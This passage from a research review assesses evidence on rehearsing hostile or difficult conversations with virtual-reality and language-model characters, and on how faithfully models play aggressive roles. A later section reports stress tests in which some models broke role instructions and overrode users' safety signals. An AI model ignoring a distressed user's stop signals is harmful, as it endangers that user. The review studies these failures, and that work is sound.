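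The largest recent comparison shows how hard it is to deliver exposure in ordinary clinics. Arnfred, Zeka and colleagues (2025), in *Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Virtual Reality Exposure Versus In-Vivo Exposure*, randomly assigned 177 Danish patients, most with social anxiety and some with agoraphobia, to 14 weeks of group therapy with either virtual or real-life exposure. Patients in the virtual group wore headsets in the therapy room and watched films of situations such as lunchtime small talk or a presentation at work. The two groups improved by almost the same amount, differing by 0.03 standard deviations after treatment and 0.10 a year after it began.

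That does not show that the treatments are equally good. The researchers had planned for 302 patients, and about a third of the scores were missing after treatment and nearly half at one year. Patients also got little exposure, averaging 85 minutes in the virtual groups and 121 in the others, when the manuals called for 360. Both groups did real-life exposure as homework, which would further shrink any difference. The trial recorded no serious adverse events, but the clinics eventually declined to continue because they doubted that the virtual treatment suited these patients. Patients found the headsets distressing in a group and had trouble concentrating on the films with other people in the room.

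### How hostile the opponents were

In most of these trials, the simulated people watched the participants but did not attack them. The table lists the harshest things the simulated people did.

| Trial | Who or what controlled them | Harshest behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| My Voice, My Choice | Live actor | Sexual pressure that grew more aggressive when the girl refused |
| Molly Porter | Scripted program | Inappropriate conduct as an interviewer |
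| Kampmann and colleagues | Therapist in another room | Questions and awkward conversation |
| Chard and colleagues | Phone app with filmed scenes | Watching and listening |
| Arnfred and colleagues | Film | Watching, small talk and agoraphobic situations |

My Voice, My Choice is the only one of these trials that combined sustained hostility with a measure of what other people later did to participants. The Molly Porter trials measured whether participants got real jobs, but neither compared people who had met her inappropriate version with people who had met only the friendly one. Any benefit may have come entirely from practising answers rather than from her rudeness.

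The difference matters because performing in front of people and being judged by them are separate fears. *Effectiveness and User Experience of Virtual Reality for Social Anxiety Disorder* reports that Anderson's virtual-exposure patients gained 1.19 standard deviations in confidence as speakers, while their fear of negative evaluation fell by only 0.29. Chard and colleagues cite three other trials of virtual exposure that found no reduction in this fear. A polite audience lets people practise speaking, but it may teach them little about whether they could bear criticism.

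A small trial in Iranian teenagers offers a hint that exposure helps more when it includes the feared event. Azimisefat, Ravanbod and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Reality Exposure‐Enhanced Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, assigned 51 adolescents with social anxiety to CBT with virtual exposure, CBT with imagined exposure or a waiting list. The virtual exposure group visited a shop, performed at a party and spoke to audiences, all in simulation. The imagined exposure group wrote a few sentences in which their worst social fears came true, and read them aloud repeatedly. Both treatment groups improved more than the waiting list, but social anxiety was lower after imagined exposure than after virtual exposure, by 0.87 standard deviations at the end of treatment and 0.73 three months later.

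Azimisefat and colleagues had predicted the opposite result. Because the first author delivered the treatments, any bias from the therapist's expectations would probably have favoured virtual reality. One possible explanation is that the written stories contained the humiliation the teenagers feared, whereas the virtual scenes contained only people who might have humiliated them, but the trial did not test this difference on its own. Another is that imagined scenes can fit a person's own fears more closely than four ready-made ones. The analysis included only the teenagers who completed every questionnaire, 17 in each group.

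Clemmensen, Bouchard and colleagues (2020), in *EXPOSURE IN VIRTUAL REALITY FOR SOCIAL ANXIETY DISORDER*, argue that virtual reality can show patients worse reactions than they would normally meet, so that they learn they can handle even ridicule. Their planned trial uses milder scenes. Patients ride a bus, enter a school cafeteria and attend a job interview, and the therapist encourages them to do something embarrassing, such as putting a napkin on their head. The film can branch depending on whether a patient speaks to the bus driver, but it can't respond to what the patient says.

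Clinicians in the Danish group-therapy trial complained of the same limitation. Many of their patients feared conversation most, but they could not hold one with people on film. Arnfred and colleagues suggest replacing the filmed people with characters that a language model controls.

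## Studies of practice with language-model opponents

In these studies, managers, trainee counsellors, students and members of the public practised with characters played by language models, usually in one sitting and always by text. The characters were late for work, stubborn, sceptical or upset, but rarely abusive. The studies are therefore better evidence about practising difficult conversations than about facing hostility. Several also used older, weaker models such as GPT-4, so a current model might play the same characters better.

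### Managers and a difficult employee

In *ConvoDojo*, Cross, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested a program built by their employer, the Toyota Research Institute, for managers who put off awkward conversations. In the first scenario, the user has to tell an employee called Jordan to stop arriving late. In the second, the user has to talk to Grace, a high performer who has become openly critical of a colleague and sometimes hostile to him. Each conversation lasts about five minutes.

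The researchers recruited 145 US managers online and randomly assigned them to three versions of the conversation with Jordan. One group only practised. A second also got a score and written feedback afterwards. The third group, which used the full system, got the same feedback and also read tips beforehand from Crucial Conversations, a framework for tense discussions that advises people, for example, to separate facts from their own interpretations. Everyone then used the full system for the conversation with Grace.

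Managers' confidence in handling such conversations rose by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They also said they would do about five fewer minutes of paperwork to avoid one, but nobody had to do any paperwork, and the amount of money they would pay to avoid the conversation did not change significantly. All three groups practised, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and confidence may have risen for another reason, such as the managers guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

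An AI judge scored how well the managers followed Crucial Conversations. The average score rose by 0.10 between the two conversations, about 0.6 standard deviations of the individual changes. The gain looks like transfer because Grace's problem was new to the managers. However, two of the groups first saw the tips just before they met Grace, and she may have been easier to talk to than Jordan.

The randomised comparison is better evidence. With Grace, the full-system group scored 0.087 higher than the group that had only practised with Jordan (p = 0.03), although both groups had read the tips by then. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity with the marking scheme, since the tips, the feedback and the judge all used the same framework. A technical fault also lost the scores of 32 managers.

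Many managers complained that the simulated employees were too agreeable. One found them "more reasonable and thoughtful than those I sometimes deal with". The design probably contributed to this. When the program detected rising tension, it prompted moves to calm things down, and when managers said they were nervous, it replied that such feelings were common. A nurse who trained this way would get help just when a real father would be most hostile. The managers also had authority over the employees, whereas the nurse has little over a patient's relatives.

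### Carrying a skill over to someone new

In an earlier experiment, *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) taught 40 people a theory of conflict and tested them against a human opponent. The theory distinguishes appeals to interests ("Let's find a time that suits us both"), rights ("That's against the rules") and power ("I'll get you fired"). According to the theory, threats provoke more threats, so people should look for what both sides want.

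All 40 participants watched a four-minute video and received a list of strategies with examples. Half of them, chosen at random, then argued with characters played by GPT-4 in three scenarios. The program gave feedback on each message, suggested alternatives and showed users how the character would have reacted to them. Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-4 choose a strategy for the character and estimate how close the dispute was to a resolution before writing each reply, to keep the character from giving in too soon.

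Each participant then had a text argument with a researcher who did not know whether they had practised. The researcher started aggressively, retaliated against threats and gave way if the participant kept cooperating. Each side sent ten messages. The table shows how often participants used each strategy, on average.

| Strategy | Video and list only | Video, list and AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
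| Concrete proposals | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Threats and coercion | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Appeals to rights or rules | 0.5 | about 0 |

The increase in cooperation is a more reliable finding than the fall in threats. The differences in appeals to interests and in proposals convert to effect sizes of about 1.2 and 1.1, and both would remain significant after correcting for the eight strategies tested. The fall in threats converts to an effect size of about 0.7 and would no longer be significant after that correction.

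This was the closest any of these experiments came to a real encounter, but it was still a role-play. Participants had no stake in the dispute and were tested immediately after training. The researcher also followed much the same rules as the AI characters they had practised against, softening in response to cooperation and hardening in response to threats, whereas real relatives are less predictable. The control group probably also spent less time training, because it went straight from the video and list to the test.

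After the argument, the people who had practised rated themselves as more forceful and less yielding than the control group rated itself, even though they had made fewer threats. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that practice had made participants better at noticing their own aggression. If so, researchers who measured only self-ratings would have concluded that the practice did harm.

Two of the 20 people who practised appealed to interests only once in the argument, although both had done fairly well on a quiz about the strategies. One explained that the other person had been rude from the start and did not deserve to get their way. This participant's problem was anger, which more advice on wording would not have solved. Shaikh and colleagues also warn that their theory assumes both sides are willing to settle, but some conflicts are dangerous and the right response is to leave.

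In *IMBUE*, Lin, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to address emotions as well as wording. They asked 86 people to describe two difficult conversations in their own lives, one harder than the other. In their example, someone wants to persuade a father who keeps forgetting his medication to accept a hired helper. They instructed GPT-4 to play the other person and be hard to convince. All participants received a worksheet on DEAR MAN, a set of skills from dialectical behaviour therapy that includes describing the facts, asking clearly and staying mindful. A randomly chosen group also received suggestions and feedback on each message, which they could use to rewrite it.

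Participants practised only the easier conversation. Their fear of it fell by 25% after simulation alone and by 41% with feedback, while their confidence rose by 17% and 44%. Skill, as rated by a language model, hardly changed after simulation alone but improved with feedback, and the difference between the groups was 0.59 standard deviations. No group went without practice, so the study has a proper comparison only for the benefit of adding feedback.

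Lin and colleagues report that the improvement in skill carried over to the harder conversation, but the gains in confidence and calm did not. The nurse would find the right words for an unfamiliar relative but feel as frightened as before. The typed test did not measure whether she could use those words while her heart was racing.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers did not test skill in the harder conversation before training. They compared people's skill in that conversation after training with their skill in the easier one before training, and the difference in the feedback group was only just significant (p = 0.049). They did measure feelings about the harder conversation before and after training. Many of these improved, but not significantly, so the trial may have been too small to detect a modest transfer of confidence or calm.

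The researchers warned participants that the exchanges might become heated and gave them details of two crisis services. They observed no adverse events, but with 86 participants, the true rate could still be about 3.5%.

### What people learn without feedback

Practice without feedback made IMBUE's users feel better but did not noticeably improve their skill. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that such practice could even make one skill worse. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, they tested a program called CARE on 94 novice counsellors who had studied subjects such as psychology or social work but had less than a year of counselling experience.

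Each novice had text conversations with three simulated patients, lasting ten, twenty and ten minutes. The patients were a man who was lonely during the holidays, a veteran in court-ordered therapy who wanted to see his children, and a young adult with low self-esteem. Experienced counsellors had written rules that made the patients realistically difficult, for example by having them doubt encouragement and be reluctant to open up. During the second conversation, half the novices could read AI feedback on their replies. The researchers compared the first and last conversations.

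Among novices who practised without feedback, the share of messages that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points, an effect size of −0.52. In the feedback group it rose by 5.4 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the groups was 0.72 standard deviations. *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, credits feedback with increasing empathy, but the trial provides clearer evidence that it prevented a decline. The feedback group also got better at asking questions and reflecting back what patients had told them.

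Louie and colleagues attribute the decline to the patients' behaviour. The patients were sceptical of suggestions, and both groups learned to make fewer inappropriate ones. But the patients responded in much the same way to warm and cold replies, so novices without feedback had no reason to stay warm. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, and it matters even more when the character is hostile. A nurse might learn to bend the visiting rules if a simulated mother calmed down only when the nurse offered to do so, or might learn that kindness is pointless if the mother never calmed down.

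The novices who practised without feedback became more confident in their listening skills, by 0.44 standard deviations, while their empathy declined. On average, they underrated their skill by about 12 percentile points before practising and overrated it by about 6 afterwards. This shift did not differ significantly from the change in the feedback group. Even so, a nurse could finish an evening of practice feeling readier for angry relatives but with less empathy for them.

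In Stanford HAI's article, Ryan Louie summarizes the findings as practice builds confidence and feedback builds competence. The trial supports the claim about feedback better than the claim about practice, because everyone practised. The results are also less certain because the software that scored the messages agreed only moderately well with human experts. It was trained on the same expert-marked conversations as the program that gave the feedback, so the feedback group may have been learning to satisfy the particular experts who marked those conversations.

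The largest experiment shows more clearly how little a short spell of practice achieves by itself. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 US adults to comfort characters who had, for example, lost a job or a family member. Each person had three four-minute conversations. Between conversations, one group received no help, another watched two videos of a human coach totaling about a minute and a half, a third received feedback from an AI coach, and a fourth received both. The table shows how each type of help affected empathic communication overall, and what percentages of people improved or got worse by more than measurement error would explain.

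| Help between conversations | Effect (standard deviations) | Clearly improved | Clearly got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (comparison group) | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% | 0.4% |

Personal feedback worked best, but the videos had more than half the effect of the AI coach in a fraction of the time. Any trial of a sophisticated AI trainer should therefore include a quick alternative like these videos. The average effects are large by the usual convention, but only about a quarter of people clearly improved, even with both kinds of help.

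An AI judge also produced these scores, but Kumar and colleagues compared them with human ratings. They asked 150 raters which of two conversations showed more empathy. When the judge's scores differed by five points, the raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time. When the scores differed by one point, they chose it no more often than chance. The AI coach raised scores by about three points on average, so the person being comforted might notice the improvement in only some conversations.

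Participants were poor judges of their own performance. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown a good deal of understanding, but the AI judge gave that rating in only 9% of cases. People who rated themselves highly scored hardly any better than people who did not. Self-rated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring skill, though it is much easier to collect.

People in the group with only the AI coach copied a full recommended phrase in just 1.3% of conversations, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that nurses trained by an AI would repeat its wording. But the characters were sad and wanted comfort, and none of them blamed the user for their troubles. An angry mother in intensive care may need the same understanding, but the nurse would have to offer it while being insulted.

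### Willingness and behaviour outside the study

None of the experiments described so far followed people back into their own lives. *Supporting Bystander Intervention Through Conversational AI* (Bae, Trenfield and colleagues, 2026) reports two that tried to, after training students to step in when they saw someone being mistreated. A chatbot based on the language model Claude taught the students five options: confront the person responsible, cause a distraction, get help, record the incident or check on the target later. It then described scenes of racism, sexism, bullying or pressure to drink, asked for at least three possible responses to each and commented on the answers. The students planned what they would do without anyone arguing back.

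The first experiment randomly assigned 91 students at one US college to four weekly sessions with the chatbot, four weekly sessions of writing about the same subject, or neither. Students reported which of 15 ways of intervening they had used in the past month, and the researchers calculated the share used, leaving out situations the student had not met. By the end of the sessions, this share had risen by 16.6 percentage points more in the chatbot group than in the group that did neither. The plausible range for this difference was −4 to 37 points, so the result is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a large benefit.

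The experiment was unlikely to give a clear answer. Bae and colleagues had planned for 300 students but had 91, and only 16 of those completed the final survey a month after the sessions, including five from the chatbot group. Before the training, that group had reported intervening in 83% of relevant situations, which left little room for improvement. Nobody observed what the students did, so the high figure may reflect how they like to see themselves.

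Students in the chatbot group became more willing to intervene than untrained students, by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. But they did not differ significantly from the students who had only written about the subject. Some of the students in the writing group had also chatted with the program that collected their entries, which made the comparison less clear.

The second experiment, which separated these two groups more clearly, recruited 120 students from across the United States and cut the training to two sessions. Afterwards, the chatbot group was 15.6 points more confident than the untrained group on a 100-point scale, but only 4.7 points more confident than the writing group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group's confidence had not risen significantly, so part of its advantage came from a fall in the untrained group's confidence. Ten minutes of reflection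 a week may do about as much for confidence as ten minutes with a chatbot. Bae and colleagues also asked these students about real-life interventions, before the training and in the final survey, but their summary of both experiments reports gains in confidence and willingness and does not mention any in behaviour.

A trial needs to be much larger to measure real behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers need results from about 175 people in each of two groups. About a third of the students in the second bystander experiment did not complete the final survey. Researchers would have to recruit about 255 people per group at that rate, or about 1,000 at the first experiment's rate.

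Behaviour also depends on whether people are willing to start a difficult conversation. *ConvoDojo* found that 53% of managers would in principle give up money to avoid one. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations* (2026) addresses the same reluctance in personal relationships and proposes that chatbots could help people prepare.

Arguing with a chatbot may make people more willing to talk to opponents. Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments in which 1,035 people talked to chatbots that opposed their most polarised political views. People's views became less polarised. Chatbots that listened well and were receptive also made people warmer towards human opponents and more willing to talk to them than less receptive chatbots did.

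This suggests that a considerate opponent may be better for people who avoid disagreement. It doesn't show that practice with one prepares them for someone who shouts, and the researchers measured willingness rather than what people later did. The change in opinion would also be unwelcome in other kinds of training. The nurse has to keep the mother out of the unit until it is safe, so practice that made the nurse easier to persuade would make her worse at her job.

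### Exposure for social anxiety

People with social anxiety often avoid conversations because they fear them, so language models could help with exposure as well as rehearsal. The studies so far are small. In one, ten people spent six days using VChatter, a program that offers conversations at low, medium and high levels of exposure. In another, 19 users and five therapists tested a tool for imaginal exposure, in which people picture what they fear.

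Studies of this size can show whether people find a program usable and what therapists dislike about it. They are too small to establish whether it reduces anxiety, because a few people's good or bad weeks could account for any change, and they are even less informative about safety.

Imaginal exposure deserves a larger trial. In an Iranian study of socially anxious teenagers, those who wrote down their worst fears and read them aloud improved more than those who practised in virtual reality. A language model could help someone turn those fears into a convincingly detailed scene. But the teenagers had a therapist, and a model could also write a scene too distressing for someone to face alone.

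### The outcomes measured so far

The table shows the controlled studies' results for each outcome on the ladder, from distress to long-term mental health. A dash means there is no result.

| Study | Distress | Confidence or self-rating | Rated skill | Real encounters | Mental health months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross and colleagues | – | Rose slightly, with no untrained group | Full system beat practice alone | – | – |
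| Shaikh and colleagues | – | Rated themselves as more forceful | More cooperation in a role-play with a person | – | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Less fear of the practised conversation | Rose, and rose more with feedback | Improved only with feedback | – | – |
| Louie and colleagues | Some frustration during practice | Rose modestly with or without feedback | Empathy fell without feedback | – | – |
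| Kumar and colleagues | – | Almost unrelated to skill | Improved with videos or AI feedback | – | – |
| Bae and colleagues | – | Higher than in the untrained group, but not than in the writing group | – | No significant change in the first experiment, by self-report | – |

The last column is empty, and the column for real encounters has a single entry, based on students' own reports. No study in the table measured whether anyone slept better, stayed in a job or coped with an actual aggressor. The distress column also contains little. Lin and colleagues asked about fear before and after practice but not during it. Louie and colleagues asked how discouraged or stressed people had felt in each conversation, and between 30% and 40% reported moderate to high frustration, even though the simulated patients were not hostile.

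The results in the rated-skill column are much stronger evidence for feedback than for the opponent. In the studies by Lin, Louie and Kumar, everyone talked to a similar character, and the groups differed in the help they received. Only the Rehearsal experiment compared people who had faced an AI opponent with people who had not, and then tested both against a person. Its users also received feedback throughout, so the benefit may have come from the feedback rather than from arguing with the AI.

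Rehearsal's characters also came closest to open hostility, since they could threaten and accuse. No trial seems to have had a language model insult or threaten users and then tracked how those users handled real encounters. Such a trial would be difficult but possible. The Canadian trial of resistance training followed participants for a year, and abuse is frequent enough on many hospital wards that researchers could study it in less time.

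## Tests of whether AI can play a hostile person and whether people react

Practice with a simulated aggressor can fail because the character gives in as soon as the user says something kind, or because the user dismisses it as just a program. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. Some compare what models and people write in the same disputes, and others measure how anxious people become in front of virtual characters.

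### Models and people in the same disputes

In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues compared 248 arguments between people with 1,000 between language models. All used the same invented dispute over a sports jersey meant for the buyer's sick nephew, in which the buyer and seller argue about a refund, a bad review and an apology. Each model argued with a copy of itself, and the researchers gave both copies personality profiles in the same proportions as among the human participants.

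Kwon and colleagues used a classifier to score the anger in every message, then compared the total anger and how it rose and fell. To compare the rise and fall, they stretched one conversation's curve to line up with another's and measured the remaining difference. They then sorted the messages into appeals to interests, rights and power, the categories in the theory that the Rehearsal program taught. The last two columns of the table show how much more the models differed from people than people differed from one another, so zero would be a perfect match.

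| | Total anger | Gap in the course of anger | Gap in strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The models expressed more anger than the people did, despite their reputation for being agreeable, and their anger varied less from one conversation to the next. But angry language did not make their characters stubborn. Claude's characters expressed the most anger and almost never walked away from the dispute, while Gemini's walked away in 53% of cases. A simulated mother could likewise swear at the nurse and then accept the first compromise.

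Personality settings also affect models differently than personality affects people. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, described each character with 15 adjectives, adding "very" or "a bit" to change their strength. In people, neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, mattered most. Neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, while their opponents were more likely to accept one. In GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, extraversion and agreeableness mattered more. More agreeable characters got worse deals in all three models, but no personality trait predicted how good a deal people got. A trainer who makes the simulated mother "very anxious" therefore can't assume that she will refuse to compromise as an anxious person might.

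Models looked much milder than people in a study of customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play customers served by an AI agent in the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. When the agent was unhelpful, people wrote things like "This is ridiculous", while the models tended to suggest another approach. The agent completed 64% of tasks with human customers and up to 78% with simulated ones.

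Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably more realistic. Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The test covered only 50 tasks, so it doesn't rule out that a better prompt could improve realism.

The difference between the two scenarios probably explains much of the disagreement about anger. The jersey dispute begins with a bitter quarrel, whereas most customers begin with a routine request. Models seem able to write anger when the scenario requires it, but they don't reproduce the way people lose patience when a conversation goes badly. The people in both studies were also acting, with no real jersey or flight at stake, so real disputes may differ even more from simulated ones.

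### Why models give in

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. The model first learns to predict a vast amount of text, which includes many examples of angry people. It then learns to follow instructions. Finally, preference training rewards the kinds of replies that raters like best, which tend to be helpful, patient and conciliatory. To play an angry relative, the model has to behave in ways that this last stage discourages.

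*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully a model played moral and immoral characters before and after preference training. Its score for moral characters barely changed, from 15.9 to 16.7 points, but its score for immoral characters fell from 13.4 to 7.0. The stories it wrote about immoral characters improved after the same training, so the model had become worse at playing these characters without becoming a worse writer.

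That experiment did not measure how soon a character concedes. Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) tested other roles in *RoleFUZZER* and found that models most often broke their instructions when the role required them to refuse what the user wanted. One model, playing a tutor who must not give complete answers, broke that rule in 84% of its conversations with simulated students. Likewise, a nurse practising with a simulated mother wants the mother to calm down, and a model trained to be helpful may comply. This could explain why managers found the employees in ConvoDojo too reasonable.

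Newer models still play characters who are too cooperative. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 21 researchers who rehearsed interviews with characters played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Some warned that overly cooperative answers could hide a badly written question. Similarly, a simulated mother who softens no matter what the nurse says hides the nurse's bad replies.

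### Tests with villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to play 800 characters from fiction, divided equally among four moral levels. Another model judged the performances and deducted points whenever a portrayal didn't match the character's description.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
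| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the decline came between flawed characters and egoists, so selfishness seems to be harder for models to portray than malice. Asking models to reason before answering did not help. Skill at playing villains had little to do with general ability. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but tenth on a popular leaderboard for general conversation, while Claude Opus 4.1 ranked sixteenth at playing villains and second on the leaderboard.

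Models often replaced manipulation with shouting. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen tries to charm her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her call the rival an "arrogant fool" and had him threaten to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6 wrote a wary battle of wits. Yi and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with traits such as deceit and manipulation, which conflict with their training. Their figures for individual traits support this less clearly, since models lost slightly more points when playing loyal heroes (3.43) than manipulative villains (3.39).

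These results are fairly encouraging for the nurse. A frightened mother who loses her temper is a flawed but good character, and models played such people almost as well as they played heroes. They are worse for someone preparing to face a coercive partner or a manager who undermines staff while acting friendly. If the AI plays every opponent as someone who shouts, the user gets no practice at recognising pressure that sounds kind.

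### Controlling a conflict with rules

Simply telling an AI to be difficult tends to fail in one of two ways. According to *PatientAct* (2026), therapy clients simulated from a written profile alone open up too readily and settle their problems within a single session. Adding a "resistant" style makes them resist whether the therapist is warm or dismissive. Users learn little from either type because their own behaviour makes no difference.

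Some developers therefore have the program update a record of the character's state after every exchange. *Simulating Couple Conflict* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for trainee couples therapists, who practise with two characters, Alex and Jordan. Alex criticises and makes demands, while Jordan withdraws, which provokes Alex further. Psychologists call this the demand–withdraw cycle. The researchers based the design on earlier research, interviews with two therapists and transcripts of seven real sessions, five of which included an escalation.

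The program, which uses GPT-4o mini, works in four steps:

1. After each message from the therapist, a controller reads the recent conversation and decides which of six stages the session has reached: greeting, raising a problem, escalation, de-escalation, enactment (in which one partner tells the other about feelings such as hurt or fear) or wrapping up.
2. Fixed rules can overrule the controller. They forbid escalation in the first five turns and force it at turn seven if the couple is still discussing the problem and has not yet fought. After two consecutive turns of escalation, they force the couple to start calming down.
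3. The stage determines how each partner behaves. During escalation, Alex says "you always" and "you never" and brings up old grievances, while Jordan goes silent, turns sarcastic or hits back. Their voices and the colours of their avatars change too.
4. A separate prompt decides who speaks next. When one partner accuses the other, the two argue between themselves for up to three turns while raising a problem, or five during escalation, unless the therapist interrupts.

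Wang and colleagues compared this program with a version that told each character only their name, that they were in couples therapy, and what the couple's problem was. Twenty-one licensed therapists used both versions for 15 minutes each, in random order, without knowing how they differed. GPT-4o made the judgments in the first two rows of the table, another automated check produced the third row, and the therapists gave the ratings.

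| Measure | With stages and rules | Role only |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that fitted the demanding or withdrawing role | 71% | 5% |
| Turns that suited the stage of the conflict | 84% | 64% |
| Turns consistent with the character's earlier statements | 88% | 94% |
| Realism of responses (out of 5) | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Overall realism (out of 5) | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Expected usefulness for novices (out of 5) | 4.0 | 2.6 |

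The comparison in the first row is a little unfair to the simpler version, because nobody had told its characters to demand or withdraw. But it shows how a model behaves by default. Even in scenarios about an affair or severe depression, the role-only Alex acted as a demander in 1 of 151 turns. The therapists' ratings are more useful, and they showed the largest gap in realism during escalation. One therapist said the couple "came in and started fighting, just as they do at home".

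The rule that ends each escalation is a serious weakness for training because it moves the couple towards calm after two turns, whether the therapist has handled them well or badly. Wang and colleagues added it because some fights in a pilot study lasted so long that therapists never reached the later stages. A simulated mother who followed the same rule would teach the nurse that any two replies will calm her. A better rule would make the mother's response depend on what the nurse said, and would sometimes let a good reply fail.

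The experiment also measured realism rather than learning. Experienced therapists predicted that novices would benefit, but no novices took part. Alex and Jordan mostly attacked each other, so the therapist had to manage hostility more than endure it.

### Characters that go too far

Making a character less agreeable creates the opposite risk, that it will keep attacking someone who has had enough. Ghate and colleagues tested this with an antagonist in a game. The character had to stay menacing and in role, keep a suitable intensity, and respect players' safety signals, such as signs that they wanted to stop. Three models each played the character in 240 conversations with simulated players, who behaved in ways likely to make it break these requirements.

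Given the same instructions, two openly available models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B-it, overrode the player's safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often made the opposite mistake and broke character, in 73%. These rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers were searching for failures.

Breaking character wastes a practice session, but ignoring a distressed user could do harm. Claude broke character mostly when players tried to step outside the story, which is when a user in trouble would want it to. In the ChatGPT exercise for nurses, "End simulation" is a message the model has to interpret. A stop button in the surrounding software would work even if the model ignored the user.

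An intensity setting is also a poor guide to how much a particular remark will hurt. Suppose the nurse mentioned earlier in the chat that she once gave a patient the wrong dose. A simulated mother set to 3 out of 10 could quietly ask whether her son is safe with someone who makes mistakes like that. The question might upset the nurse more than screaming would, because it is about something she really did.

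Therapists in the Danish Challenge trial avoided such surprises by choosing the avatar's words from a list they had drawn up with the patient. A language model can make a new insult out of anything the user has typed. No experiment seems to have measured how often models do this or how it affects people. Yi and colleagues found that models are weak at manipulation, which may protect users somewhat for now, but developers of role-play characters are trying to remove this weakness. Jun and colleagues, for example, narrowed the gap between moral and immoral characters by amplifying suppressed traits as the model chose its words, without retraining it.

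### Whether people react to virtual characters

People can become anxious in front of characters they know are unreal. Pan, Gillies and colleagues (2012), in *Socially Anxious and Confident Men Interact with a Forward Virtual Woman*, put 36 men in a room-sized simulation of a party. A life-sized virtual woman walked up to each man and chatted with him for about three minutes, while a hidden operator chose her lines from about 60 recordings. Skin conductance and heart recordings showed that both confident and shy men became more stressed as she approached. The stress eased once the small talk began.

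The shy men reported less social anxiety afterwards, but this is weak evidence of a benefit. Pan and colleagues had chosen them for their unusually high scores, and extreme scores tend to move towards the average when people answer again. The study also had no comparison group of shy men who skipped the party.

The woman was friendly, so the experiment shows only that a virtual person can cause stress. Pan and colleagues describe earlier work that comes closer to hostility. People who spoke to a virtual audience that behaved negatively showed strong signs of anxiety. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants tended to show stress while giving electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. Helminen and colleagues pooled studies in 2019 and found that giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of virtual judges raised cortisol, a stress hormone.

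More convincing technology doesn't necessarily cause more anxiety. In *Sense of presence and anxiety during virtual social interactions* (Morina, Brinkman and colleagues, 2014), 38 students without social anxiety disorder talked to virtual people in situations such as a job interview or a blind date, some wearing a headset and the others watching a projector screen. The headset group felt much more as if they were really there (55 against 38 on a questionnaire), but anxiety peaked at 4.8 out of 10 in both groups. Within each group, students who felt more present were not significantly more anxious, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest link.

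Morina and colleagues also describe an experiment by Powers and colleagues in which people felt more anxious talking to a virtual person than to a real one, even though they found the real conversation more realistic. But the real person was a researcher sitting beside them on a couch, who may have been reassuring.

These results may not apply to someone practising alone by text. Morina and colleagues suggest that socially anxious patients may worry about what the watching therapist thinks of them, even when the virtual characters look crude. Research assistants were also listening to the students. Someone practising alone has no such audience, so the same insults might affect them less. They also see only text, whereas the people in these experiments faced a human figure who spoke.

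### Whether it matters that the opponent is an AI

The most direct evidence on rejection by a machine comes from the computer game Cyberball, in which players throw a virtual ball to one another and then stop throwing it to the participant. In 2004, Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson told some participants they were playing with people and others they were playing with a computer. Being left out lowered belonging and self-esteem by about the same amount in both groups. Knowing that the opponent is a program therefore doesn't reliably protect people from feeling hurt.

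Exclusion from a simple game, however, is a mild and silent rejection. An insult is a claim about the person, and people may find it easier to dismiss when it comes from a machine that has never met them. Some patients in the AVATAR2 trial found it reassuring that the scene was not real, even though they were hearing their own persecutor's words.

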